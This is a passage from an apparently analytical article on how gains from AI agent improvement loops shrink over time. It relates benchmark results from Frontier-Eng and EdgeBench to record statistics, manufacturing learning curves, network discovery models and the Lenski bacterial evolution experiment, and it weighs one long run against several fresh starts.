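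The logs would also show whether improvements come in clusters. In the record model they do not, because each improvement is independent of the last. But a structural rewrite that makes several quick refinements possible would produce a burst of improvements followed by a long gap. Einsia AI's histogram cannot show these bursts because it adds up 47 runs.

One published result is evidence against the model. If draws were independent, the best score from sixteen runs of 16 draws would on average equal the best from one run of 256, because both contain 256 draws. Einsia AI found that the single long run did better on a subset of ten tasks. This suggests that later candidates benefited from earlier ones, even though the number of improvements looks like what a process without memory would produce.

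### The size of a record depends on the upper tail

The timing of records is the same for every continuous distribution, but their size depends on the upper tail, meaning how quickly high scores become scarce.

A draw that sets a record lands at a random position among the possible scores above the old best, so on average it halves the share of candidates that could still do better. If 8% of candidates would beat the current best, about 4% would beat the next one. The size of the gain in points depends on how far apart those rare high scores are.

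The exponential distribution is the easiest case. The share of candidates above a score x is e^(−x), and this distribution has no memory. Among candidates that score above 5, the excess over 5 has the same distribution as the excess over 2 among candidates that score above 2. Every record after the first therefore adds the same amount on average. Wergen explains how to extend this to any other continuous distribution by stretching or squeezing the scale. If E is an exponential draw, then

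X = F⁻¹(1 − e^(−E))

is a draw from the distribution with cumulative function F, where F(x) is the share of candidates scoring below x. The transformation keeps scores in the same order, so the records stay at the same iterations and only their sizes change.

| Upper tail | Share of candidates above x | Average size of the kth record | Eighth record relative to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling, uniform draws | 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1 | halves each time | 1/64 |
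| Normal (bell curve) | falls roughly as e^(−x²/2) | about k^(−1/2) for large k | about 1/3 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | constant | the same |
| Heavy tail | x^(−3), for x above 1 | grows by half each time | about 11 times as large |

With a hard ceiling and uniform draws, each record covers on average half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With a heavy tail, records become rarer but bring larger gains. Records have the same 1/t frequency in all four cases, so knowing only how often a loop improves is not enough to tell which case applies.

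A decline that followed 1/k indefinitely would require a tail thinner than the normal one. The share of candidates above x would have to fall roughly as exp(−e^x), in suitable units. There would be no hard ceiling, but each further point would be far harder to reach than the last. The share above x would be 37% at x = 0, 6.6% at x = 1, 0.06% at x = 2 and about two in a billion at x = 3.

A typical Frontier-Eng run has only seven improvements, and over so short a range the gains between records from a normal distribution shrink almost exactly as 1/k. On average, the second, third and fourth records exceed their predecessors by 0.90, 0.60 and 0.47 standard deviations. A 1/k curve through the first of these values gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.45. The two diverge slowly, reaching 0.29 and 0.23 at the eighth record, and the slope of −1/2 in the table appears much later. Independent draws from a normal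 distribution would therefore come close to both of Einsia AI's laws over the measured range, so the measured size law is weak evidence for an unusually thin tail.

The first improvement, unlike later ones, is measured from the starting solution, so its size depends on how poor that solution was as well as on the tail. If the starting solution lay 1.8 standard deviations below the average candidate, the first four improvements would be in the proportions 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.26, which is close to 1/k. With a much worse starting solution, the first improvement would be much larger than the rest. This could explain why the first quarter of the run contributed at least 95% of the gain in four of the six combinations of model and framework. A tail thinner than that of a normal distribution would have a similar effect, and the shares alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

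#### The choice of scale changes the tail

The tail of the score distribution depends on how the score is calculated as well as on the task. On one Frontier-Eng task, the agent writes a program for a graphics chip, and the score is a billion divided by the running time in nanoseconds. Suppose three successive versions take 800, 400 and 200 nanoseconds. The second step saves half as much time as the first. But the scores are 1.25, 2.5 and 5 million, so the second step gains twice as many points, and returns that diminish in time saved are increasing in score.

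Erdil and Sevilla's results for human records may partly reflect this effect. They converted error rates on machine-learning benchmarks to log-odds before measuring improvements. On that scale, cutting the error from 10% to 5% is almost the same improvement as cutting it from 5% to 2.5%, although the first removes twice as many percentage points. The conversion would make the decline shallower than it is in raw error rates. Their slopes of −0.57 for machine learning and −1.30 for the first ten records in each speedrun category therefore do not by themselves show that returns diminish more slowly in machine learning than in speedrunning.

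Frontier-Eng also mixes tasks with very different tails. In the nine-model comparison, three models scored 99.9946 on a portfolio task where solutions are measured against a known optimum. On a chip-programming task with a starting score of 0.78, final scores ranged from 0.89 to 1,253. Einsia AI's size curve is a median across tasks this varied, so even if it falls as 1/k, improvement sizes on individual tasks may follow quite different laws.

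### Random search near a cost floor

Economists used similar reasoning to explain why products become cheaper as factories make more of them. Since Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, researchers have often found that unit cost falls as a power law in the total number produced. In a typical case, the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, proposed that costs fall this way because people in a factory search at random within a fixed population of possible methods and keep the cheapest they find.

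McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a short derivation. Suppose that cost cannot fall below zero and that new methods have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the current cost is c, a new method is cheaper with probability c. If it is cheaper, its average cost is c/2, so it saves c/2. The expected change per trial is

dc/dt ≈ −c × (c/2) = −c²/2.

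The solution falls as 2/t. This is twice too high, because the average of c² in a random search is about twice the square of the average cost. The exact average after t trials, starting from a cost of 1, is

c(t) = 1/(1 + t).

The average cost is a tenth of its starting value after nine trials and a hundredth after 99.

This is the hard-ceiling case from the table, with a floor under cost instead of a ceiling on the score. Each success removes on average half of the remaining cost, so the improvements shrink exponentially as k increases. But each halving of the cost also halves the chance of the next success. Because cost falls by a constant factor per success while the wait for a success grows by a constant factor, cost follows a power law in the number of trials. A power law in trials is therefore compatible with an exponential decline in the size of improvements from one success to the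 next.

Methods near the lowest possible cost are usually scarcer than an even spread implies. If the share of methods that cost less than c is proportional to c^γ, where a larger γ means a harder search, then the best cost after t trials falls as t^(−1/γ). Halving the cost takes twice as many trials when γ = 1 and eight times as many when γ = 3. With γ = 3, each doubling of trials therefore lowers the cost to about 80% of its previous level, which roughly matches the figure from manufacturing.

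A larger γ also makes successive improvements shrink more slowly, since each one leaves on average γ/(γ + 1) of the remaining gap. With γ = 2.6, the seventh improvement is about a seventh as large as the first, as it is under a 1/k law. The two curves differ most, proportionally, around the third improvement, which is 52% as large as the first with γ = 2.6 and 33% as large under the 1/k law. Erdil and Sevilla found that individual improvements at a given k can differ by a factor of about 50, so seven data points would not reliably distinguish a task with a hard limit from one that follows 1/k.

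Muth's theory also accounts for three features that a smooth power law misses: slower improvement at first than the later trend implies, irregular steps, and an eventual end to cost reduction. Similar formulas apply to search by computer. Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022) used extreme value statistics to derive a power law for the expected improvement from random multi-start, which runs an optimisation procedure from many random starting points and keeps the best result.

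### Linked components slow improvement

Muth treated a production method as a single thing that people replace whole. Most designs have parts, and a change to one part affects others. McNerney and colleagues modelled a design with n components whose costs add up to the total. Each component affects d components, counting itself. One attempt at improvement works as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
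2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

For large numbers of attempts, the total cost follows

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

With γ = 1 and independent parts (d = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. With d = 3 it takes eight times as many, and with d = 4 sixteen times, because several random changes have to turn out well together. If each new cost is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single draw falls below 0.1 one time in ten, while the sum of three draws falls below 0.1 only one time in 6,000.

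Adding components lengthens the slow period at the beginning, because attempts are spread over more parts, but it does not change the long-run exponent. A large design with loosely connected parts can therefore improve faster in the long run than a small one whose parts all depend on one another.

In real designs, some parts have more connections than others. Each attempt at improvement starts from one part and also changes the parts it affects. How fast a part improves depends on the size of the smallest such group that includes it. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and eventually accounts for most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated 50,000 histories for each of three seven-part designs. When four parts were equally slow, the total cost fell steadily. When one part was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped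 sharply whenever that part improved. A long plateau followed by a large gain can therefore come from the structure of a design, even if the searcher's ability stays the same.

In the model, the chance of success still falls as 1/t in the long run when each attempt changes only one group of parts and keeps the rest of the current design. The candidates are then far from independent, and there are more successes than when each attempt replaces the whole design. Suppose a design has ten independent parts and the search makes 500 attempts. Each part gets about 50 attempts and improves about 3.5 times, for a total of about 35 improvements. Replacing the whole design each time gives about six. The median of seven in Frontier-Eng is much closer to the figure for whole replacement, which fits OpenEvolve's tendency to produce large rewrites. The comparison is only suggestive, because repeated or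 tied candidates would also lower the count.

The model assumes a blind search, but McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that human engineers can draw on science, engineering and past designs. The same weakness arises when the model is applied to an AI agent. An agent that changes three linked parts can choose the second and third changes to suit the first. In the memory-allocator task, storing a header for each block makes it possible to merge free blocks, and a competent programmer would write the header and the merging code to work together. For such a programmer, changing three linked parts may be no harder than changing one. GPT-OSS-120B, however, managed such changes only one at a time. The number of parts a model can successfully change together may therefore matter more than the number of links in the design.

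All of these models also assume a fixed set of possibilities. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises them for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, which can create new options. An older economic model, in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), includes something similar. It treats applied research as search within a given distribution and basic research as work that shifts the distribution. If both continue at a constant level, technology eventually advances at the same rate as basic knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap between current practice and basic knowledge, but does not raise the long-run rate. In an improvement loop, extra iterations resemble applied research, while a new idea that makes better programs reachable, or a better model writing the candidates, resembles basic research.

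More draws can also substitute for a better distribution, but the number required may be enormous. Jones (2022) showed that ideas drawn from a thin-tailed distribution can sustain exponential economic growth if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations of existing ideas. Twenty ideas can be combined in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. An agent that evaluates one candidate per iteration cannot come close to that rate of growth, however many combinations are possible.

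## Total progress: does the curve have a ceiling?

Whether total progress has a ceiling depends on how quickly gains become rarer and smaller. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. *Frontier-Eng* gives one law for the frequency of improvements and another for their size, but no formula for the total. The calculation below combines the two laws and is not from the paper.

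Under the 1/t law, a run of T iterations produces about K = ln T + 0.577 improvements. If the kth improvement is 1/k as large as the first, together they add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about ln K + 0.577. The total gain is therefore

G(T) ≈ ln(ln T + 0.577) + 0.577,

measured in units of the first improvement. It grows as the logarithm of a logarithm, which is extremely slow.

| Iterations | Expected improvements | Total gain (first improvement = 1) |
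|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.8 | 2.56 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 3.28 |
| 1 trillion | 28.2 | 3.93 |
| 10⁴³ | 99.6 | 5.18 |

Total progress has no upper limit in the formula, but in practice it effectively stops growing. Einsia AI's 500-iteration runs produced a median of seven improvements, which by the formula add up to 2.59 times the size of the first. Doubling that total would take about 100 improvements, which would require about 10⁴³ iterations. At a billion iterations per second, that would take more than ten quadrillion times the age of the universe.

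The value of doubling the total depends on how improvements are measured. Suppose the sizes are measured on a logarithmic scale of speed, so that equal sizes mean equal percentage gains, and the first improvement makes a program twice as fast. Seven improvements then make it about six times as fast as it was originally, and 100 make it about 36 times as fast. That would be a large gain, but it would take too long to reach in practice.

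The figure of 10⁴³ also depends heavily on the exact form of the laws. In the record model, independent draws from a normal distribution come close to both laws over the first few improvements if the starting solution is 1.8 standard deviations below the average candidate. Under that model, doubling the gain of a 500-iteration run would take about 400 trillion iterations, which is still out of reach but smaller than 10⁴³ by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

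### An exponent of exactly 1 is the dividing line

The 1/k law lies on the border between totals that have a limit and totals that don't. We can group the improvements by doublings of k: the second, then the third and fourth, then the fifth to the eighth, and so on, so that each group has twice as many improvements as the one before. If sizes fall as 1/k, each improvement is also about half as large, so every group adds roughly the same amount and the total grows without limit. If sizes fall as k^(−1.2), each group eventually adds only 87% as much as the one before, and the total approaches a limit. If they fall as k^(−0.8), each group eventually adds about 15% more than the one before, and the total again has no limit.

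| Size of kth improvement | Seventh, relative to first | Total after 7 | Total after 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−0.8) | 0.21 | 3.04 | 8.13 | none |
| k^(−1) | 0.14 | 2.59 | 5.19 | none |
| k^(−1.2) | 0.10 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 5.59 |

A limit, where one exists, may have little practical effect. If the size of the kth improvement is proportional to k^(−1.2), even a run that reached 100 improvements would have achieved less than two-thirds of its possible gain.

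One run is hardly enough to distinguish these cases. If improvements scatter around the trend as widely as the human records that Erdil and Sevilla studied, a slope estimated from seven improvements has a standard error of about 0.6. Pooling 47 such runs would reduce the error to about 0.09, if every task had the same underlying slope. That would probably be enough to tell −0.8 from −1.2, but if the true slope were −0.9 or −1.1, the estimate could easily fall on the wrong side of −1. Einsia AI fixed the slope at −1, so its fit doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling.

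The frequency law has the same dividing line, at an exponent of −1. If the chance of an improvement fell as t^(−1.2), a run with seven improvements in its first 500 iterations would on average end up with fewer than ten, however long it continued. Its total gain would then be limited even if later improvements were as large as the first. If the chance fell as t^(−0.8) and sizes fell as 1/k, the total would grow roughly as ln T instead of ln(ln T).

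Even a much longer series may not show whether progress has a ceiling. Erdil and Sevilla's average slope for speedruns was steeper than −1 when they used the first ten records in each category, but slightly shallower than −1 when they used the first 50. Ignoring random scatter, the fit to ten records implies that a typical record will never fall below about 59% of its first value. The fit to 50 records implies that it will pass that level after roughly 125 improvements and keep falling towards zero.

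Taken literally, the fit to more data implies that players could eventually finish a game in zero seconds, which is impossible. It may still describe the next hundred records well. A power law fitted far from a limit can miss the limit because the data don't yet reflect it. Erdil and Sevilla interpreted the shallow slope for machine-learning benchmarks this way. They expected most error rates to have a floor above zero but saw no sign of it in the records up to 2021, so they concluded that performance was still far from the floor. They expected the decline to steepen as performance approached it.

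### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

ByteDance's Seed research group describes diminishing returns with a formula that has a ceiling. Its benchmark, *EdgeBench*, has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional office work, 13 in formal mathematics and eight in games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and up to 320 on one.

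An agent works on each task for 12 hours. It can run its own tests any number of times, and can also submit its work to a separate judge that scores it against hidden tests. To record progress between submissions, the system also scores snapshots of the work at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the results. Five models made three runs on every task, and the developers averaged the best score so far across tasks.

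| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The models differ much more in how high they score than in when they slow down. After two hours, each had reached between 70% and 76% of its 12-hour score. Scores also vary by kind of work. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 averaged 67.4 on software engineering but only 36.5 on combinatorial optimisation.

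The developers fitted each average with a log-sigmoid curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β controls how sharply the curve rises when time is on a logarithmic scale. This β is unrelated to Erdil and Sevilla's slope. The fit has an R² of at least 0.997 for all five models.

To test the curve's forecasts, the developers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and extended it to 12. The root-mean-square error was below one point for every model. The forecasts succeeded, but the test was easier than it may seem. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no progress after 6.5 hours would have been wrong by only about two points. GPT-5.4 drifted away from its forecast, possibly because service interruptions became more frequent in the second half of its runs.

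The developers also ran four models on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two models on 18 tasks for 72 hours. S-curves fit both sets of runs with an R² of at least 0.993, but the developers fitted new curves to these longer runs instead of extending the 12-hour ones. The results show that an S-shape still fits after three days, but they don't show whether the ceiling estimated after 12 hours stayed the same.

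Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The table gives each curve's typical error in points, pooled over the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs.

| Curve | Ceiling? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | yes | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | yes | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | yes | 0.402 |
| Weibull | yes | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | no | 0.717 |

The developers acknowledge that they cannot choose between the four S-curves on such small differences, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because they have a theory that explains it. A larger gap is that the comparison includes only one curve without a ceiling, a straight line in log time, which adds the same number of points with every doubling of the hours. This line cannot slow down on that scale, and it has two adjustable parameters while the others have three. Its poor fit rules out steady growth in log time, but not a curve that slows down yet never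 stops rising, such as the ln(ln T) curve from the two laws.

### How the log-sigmoid curve follows from a model of discovery

The developers' theory treats a task as a network of small units of score, where finding one unit can make others easier to find. In software, for example, getting a program to run makes it possible to debug the rest, and in mathematics, proving a lemma can help with later steps.

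1. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already unlocked. Each locked unit i has a chance of being unlocked that is proportional to the help it gets from unlocked units. If K_ij is the help that unit j gives to unit i, the rate is η·Σ K_ij, summed over all unlocked j. The constant η converts help into progress.

2. The expected growth of the score is the sum of these rates over all locked units, with each unit weighted by its share μ_i of the score. It therefore depends only on links between an unlocked unit and a locked one. The developers call this boundary the frontier.

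3. Suppose the network is well mixed, so that any large group of unlocked units gives any large group of locked ones about as much help as their sizes would suggest. The total help across the frontier is then proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because little is unlocked to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to unlock.

4. Suppose also that each extra level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a fixed factor, while the agent searches at a constant rate. The level it reaches then grows as the logarithm of time, which gives

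 dx/d(ln t) = β·x(1 − x).

5. Rearranging and integrating gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = β·ln(t/t_mid). Solving for x gives 1/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β), and multiplying by S_max gives the fitted curve.

The ceiling is an assumption of this derivation, because the set of attainable units is fixed from the start. The developers say that S_max describes what is attainable over the period they fitted and may not be an absolute upper bound. If working longer made new improvements possible, S_max would rise. Scores also run from 0 to 100, so the benchmark would have a ceiling even if the underlying work could improve indefinitely.

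The mixing assumption is doubtful for tasks with bottlenecks. If an agent must prove one hard lemma before it can make any other progress on a proof, its score may stay flat for hours and then rise quickly. The developers list bottlenecks as one way the law could fail, along with tasks where a few units account for most of the score.

Applying the formula to the benchmark average, not just to single tasks, also requires all tasks to reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at about the same speed. Suppose half of the tasks are complete and the other half have not begun. The average x is then 0.5, where the formula gives the fastest growth, but x(1 − x) is zero for every task, so nothing is growing. Some spread in timing and speed seems almost certain with tasks as different as office work and theorem proving. The average could still be S-shaped, but β would then partly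 measure the mix of tasks.

### How gains decline late in a run

The theory also implies how quickly gains shrink. Changing from log time back to ordinary time gives

dS/dt = S_max·β·x(1 − x)/t.

Late in a run, x is close to 1 and the remaining share, 1 − x, is close to (t_mid/t)^β, so gains per hour fall in proportion to t^(−1−β). Under the two laws from *Frontier-Eng*, the expected gain at iteration t, which is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its size, is about 1/(t·(ln t + 0.577)). Both expressions contain a factor of 1/t. The log-sigmoid curve's additional factor of t^(−β) shrinks gains fast enough to put a ceiling on total progress, but the two laws' additional factor of roughly 1/ln t does not.

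With β = 1, each doubling of time late in a run adds half as much as the doubling before it. Under the two laws, going from 1,000 to 2,000 iterations adds 91% as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4 and 4.1 points between hours 4 and 8, or 61% as much. This is far below 91%, but the two laws give a lower percentage early in a run, and two hours of work may not correspond to 500 iterations.

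A fairer comparison lets both formulas adjust to the data. In a fit made for this text to Opus 4.8's six scores in the table, the log-sigmoid curve has a ceiling of about 55, a midpoint of about 48 minutes and a β close to 1. A curve without a ceiling,

S(t) = 41.9 + 10.2·ln(ln t + 0.06), with t in hours,

fits the same six scores equally well. Both have a typical error of about 0.12 points. The unbounded curve is not a replacement for the log-sigmoid, since it gives no sensible score during the first hour. But ceilings concern the end of a run, and from hour 2 to hour 12 these scores do not distinguish a curve that stops at 55 from one that never stops.

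The two curves separate slowly after that. At 28 hours they predict 53.4 and 54.4, and at 72 hours 54.3 and 56.9. Running Opus 4.8 on all 134 tasks for 72 hours could probably show which curve fits better. The existing 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks, so their scores cannot be compared with these predictions.

### Smooth averages and jagged runs

Few runs in *EdgeBench* look like the average. Some climb steadily, while others have long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to use detector data to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent found that its largest remaining error was in estimating the speed and separation of the two black holes. It improved this part of the score from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions, five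 of which raised its best overall score.

Across the whole run, 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. If the submissions had been independent draws, only about six would be expected to set a new best score. Improvements made up three of the first 11 submissions, seven of 40 in a later phase, and five of 17 in the fifth hour, so they did not clearly become rarer. The developers chose this run as an illustration, and it may not be typical, but it is good evidence that an agent can build on its earlier attempts for hours. The developers also found that one continuous run beat several fresh starts with the same total time, which supports the same conclusion.

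Averaging across tasks can produce a smooth decline in gains that no single task shows. For example, runs on 100 tasks might each make a single jump from zero to their final score, at a different time on each task. If half of the jumps happen within 48 minutes, three-quarters within 2.4 hours and 90% within 7.2 hours, the average score follows a log-sigmoid curve with β = 1. Gains in the average shrink because fewer and fewer tasks have yet to jump, and the network theory plays no part.

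A high R² is weak evidence for any particular formula. A running best never falls, and most of the variation in these averages comes from the large rise at the beginning, which any reasonable curve can fit. Even the straight line in log time, which clearly has the wrong shape, has an R² of 0.97 for Opus 4.8's six scores. Successive points are also not independent, because the best score at hour 10 includes everything achieved by hour 8. Predicting later data is a stronger test, especially over a period long enough for the competing curves to diverge.

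### Bacteria that passed a predicted ceiling

Biologists have run such a test on a much longer series. In 1988, Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later grow evolved bacteria together with the ancestor and compare their growth rates. An evolved population's fitness, w, is its growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

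This experiment resembles an improvement loop in some ways. Mutation introduces changes, competition for sugar selects the useful ones, and these accumulate in a constant environment. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how fitness rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations, when single mutations had large effects, and then rose substantially more slowly. Many biologists would have expected fitness to level off as the bacteria ran out of ways to improve.

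In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions:

- with a ceiling, w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4,431);
- without a ceiling, w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.0950.

The curve with a ceiling is a hyperbola. Dividing the numerator and denominator by t gives a gain of 0.7007/(1 + 4,431/t), which is the *EdgeBench* formula with β = 1. By this formula, the populations had reached 92% of their maximum gain at 50,000 generations. Opus 4.8 had reached 93% of the ceiling of 55 estimated above after 12 hours.

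The hyperbola and the power law both fitted the bacterial data well, but the power law fitted better. A more informative test fitted each curve to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used it to predict the rest. The hyperbola consistently underestimated later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, using a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the opponent to measure small differences more precisely.

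| Generations | Measured gain | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole period | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The populations gained almost four times as much as the hyperbola predicted. The hyperbola's estimate of fitness at generation 40,000 was 1.631. Adding the measured 5.1% gain brings fitness to about 1.714, which is above the hyperbola's maximum of 1.701. The power law's prediction for the whole period was also too low, by a margin that chance would produce only about 3.5% of the time. During the experiment, three of the nine populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, which increase the supply of new candidates and speed up adaptation.

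The power law's advantage over the hyperbola in the original fit was smaller than it first appears. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data up to generation 50,000. The 2013 study had fitted its curves to all the populations but tested the fit against averages, which gave correlations of 0.986 for the power law and 0.969 for the hyperbola. Against the unaveraged measurements, Fink and Manhart found 0.837 and 0.826. The power law still fitted better, including under a different definition of fitness. They also showed that, in principle, the same bacteria could reach a limit under one definition of fitness and keep improving under another, so whether there appears to be a ceiling can depend on how fitness is defined.

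The bacterial result shows that a ceiling estimated from a curve that is still rising can be too low. It is evidence against a hyperbola in particular. A log-sigmoid with a smaller β bends more gradually and might have predicted the later generations better. Bacterial fitness may still have a limit, but any limit is higher than the first 50,000 generations suggested.

Wiser and colleagues explained the slowdown with a model in which a useful mutation brings a smaller benefit to bacteria that are already fitter, and lineages with different useful mutations compete with one another. Together these effects produce a power law. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve "alone provides little power to distinguish between competing models", including models where mutations do not affect one another's benefits. The paper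 therefore also examined how mutations accumulated over time. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a record of every change it made and what each one contributed, in addition to its best score.

An unbounded curve can also rise much faster than ln(ln T). According to the fitted power law, doubling the fitness gain of the first 60,000 generations would take about 2.4 million generations. That is 40 times as long, or about a thousand years at the laboratory's pace.

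## Dividing a fixed budget: one long run, several short ones, or an early stop

An agent with a budget of 256 iterations on a task can spend them all on one run, or divide them among several fresh runs and keep the best result. If every candidate were an independent draw, as in the record model, the choice would make no difference. One long run should do better if later candidates build on earlier ones, while several short runs should do better if the agent tends to get stuck on its first idea, because each fresh start is another chance at a good one.

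### Tests with equal numbers of iterations

For *Frontier-Eng*, Einsia AI ran this comparison with GPT-OSS-120B in OpenEvolve on ten of the 47 tasks. It tried many combinations of number and length of runs, and divided each combination's best score on a task by the highest score from any combination. These are the averages for the combinations that use all 256 iterations:

| Runs | Iterations per run | Average relative score |
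|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

Einsia AI concludes that one long run beats several shorter ones, but the difference is large only when each run shrinks to 16 iterations. Dividing the budget among up to four runs lowers scores by only about 1%, which could easily be luck with ten tasks and one model.

The two decay laws predict roughly this pattern. Under them, a 64-iteration run achieves on average 91% of the gain of a 256-iteration run, and a 16-iteration run achieves 78%. Picking the best of four 64-iteration runs can plausibly make up for the 9% shortfall, but picking the best of sixteen 16-iteration runs was apparently not enough to make up for the 22% shortfall.

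The relative scores may also understate differences in improvement, because they include the starting solution's score. On the car-sensor task, where GPT-OSS-120B raised the score by less than 0.1% in 100 iterations, a run with no improvement would still get a relative score of 0.999. If several of the ten tasks were like this, the 3% loss with eight runs could be a much larger share of the improvement.

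Oved and colleagues could compare many more ways of dividing a budget because they had logs of 40 runs for each search strategy. Their tasks included scheduling language-model requests and planning data transfers between clouds. With a budget of about 800 iterations, four to seven runs of 114 to 196 iterations worked best in five of the six combinations of task and strategy. The exception was OpenEvolve on the scheduling task, where 36 runs of 22 iterations were best. However, the division hardly mattered there, since a single full run averaged 26.240 and the best of forty averaged 26.256. No run went beyond 200 iterations, so it is unknown how a single run of 800 would have done. They consider it an open problem to predict the best division without first running such a comparison.

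Even shorter runs were enough in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026). Two runs of ten iterations averaged 40.8 and one run of twenty averaged 40.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. Runs of 30 iterations scored 0.8 to 2.4 points below the best division of the same budget. These results probably overstate how well long runs do, because the long runs that remained were better than average. Of the 35 runs that ended before their planned length, 77% were doing worse than the median of the runs that continued.

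### Continuous work against fresh starts

ByteDance's researchers found a much larger advantage for long runs in *EdgeBench*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, divided in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and all the feedback it had received. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, and the researchers kept the best result. Continuous work scored 43.0, and the best of the fresh starts scored 36.1. The 43.0 is an average of three runs per task, so a single lucky run can't explain the gap.

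The gap is good evidence that agents can build on earlier work, but better ideas may not account for all of it. In every fresh attempt, the agent has to read the task, set up its tools and produce a first working version. If this takes half an hour, the agent spends three hours on it across six attempts, but only half an hour in a continuous run. The researchers tested only two-hour attempts. Two six-hour attempts would repeat much less of this work and might come closer to the continuous run's results.

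A restart discards both the agent's files and its conversation, the record of what it has read, tried and written. A separate experiment discarded only the conversation, using a setup called the Ralph loop. This starts a new session at least every two hours but keeps the files and a page of progress notes. Over 12 hours on 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. These differences are small compared with those on individual tasks, where the loop raised GPT-5.5's score by as much as 24 points and lowered it by as much as 21. The results suggest that most of the benefit of continuing comes from the saved work, though they don't show that fresh sessions are better.

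Keeping more of the conversation available to the model still helps somewhat. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account, and when the window fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Scores with the larger window were 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. If a shortage of context were the main reason that gains shrink late in a run, the gap should have widened as the agent accumulated more material. It narrowed slightly instead, so the larger window seems to help early on without preventing the later slowdown.

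### Counting the budget in tokens

Two runs with the same number of iterations can use very different numbers of tokens. For example, a search framework that puts several earlier programs into every prompt uses tokens on those programs each time. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, therefore gave every method the same 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 40 programming contest problems with no known perfect solution. The agent could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

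| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs, never revised | 96 | 1426 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| Fresh chains of six versions each | 54 | 1560 |
| ShinkaEvolve (their adaptation) | 27 | 1402 |

The short chains beat the long one by about 100 points. When the agent could see 50 public cases, the lead shrank to 73 points, which was too small to rule out chance. The short chains also scored 133 points higher than the programs that were never revised. On these problems, a few revisions were clearly a good use of the budget, but after six versions a fresh start was at least as good as continuing. ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because earlier programs filled almost half of each prompt. With twice the budget, it tested 47 programs but still did worse than a method that had tested 39.

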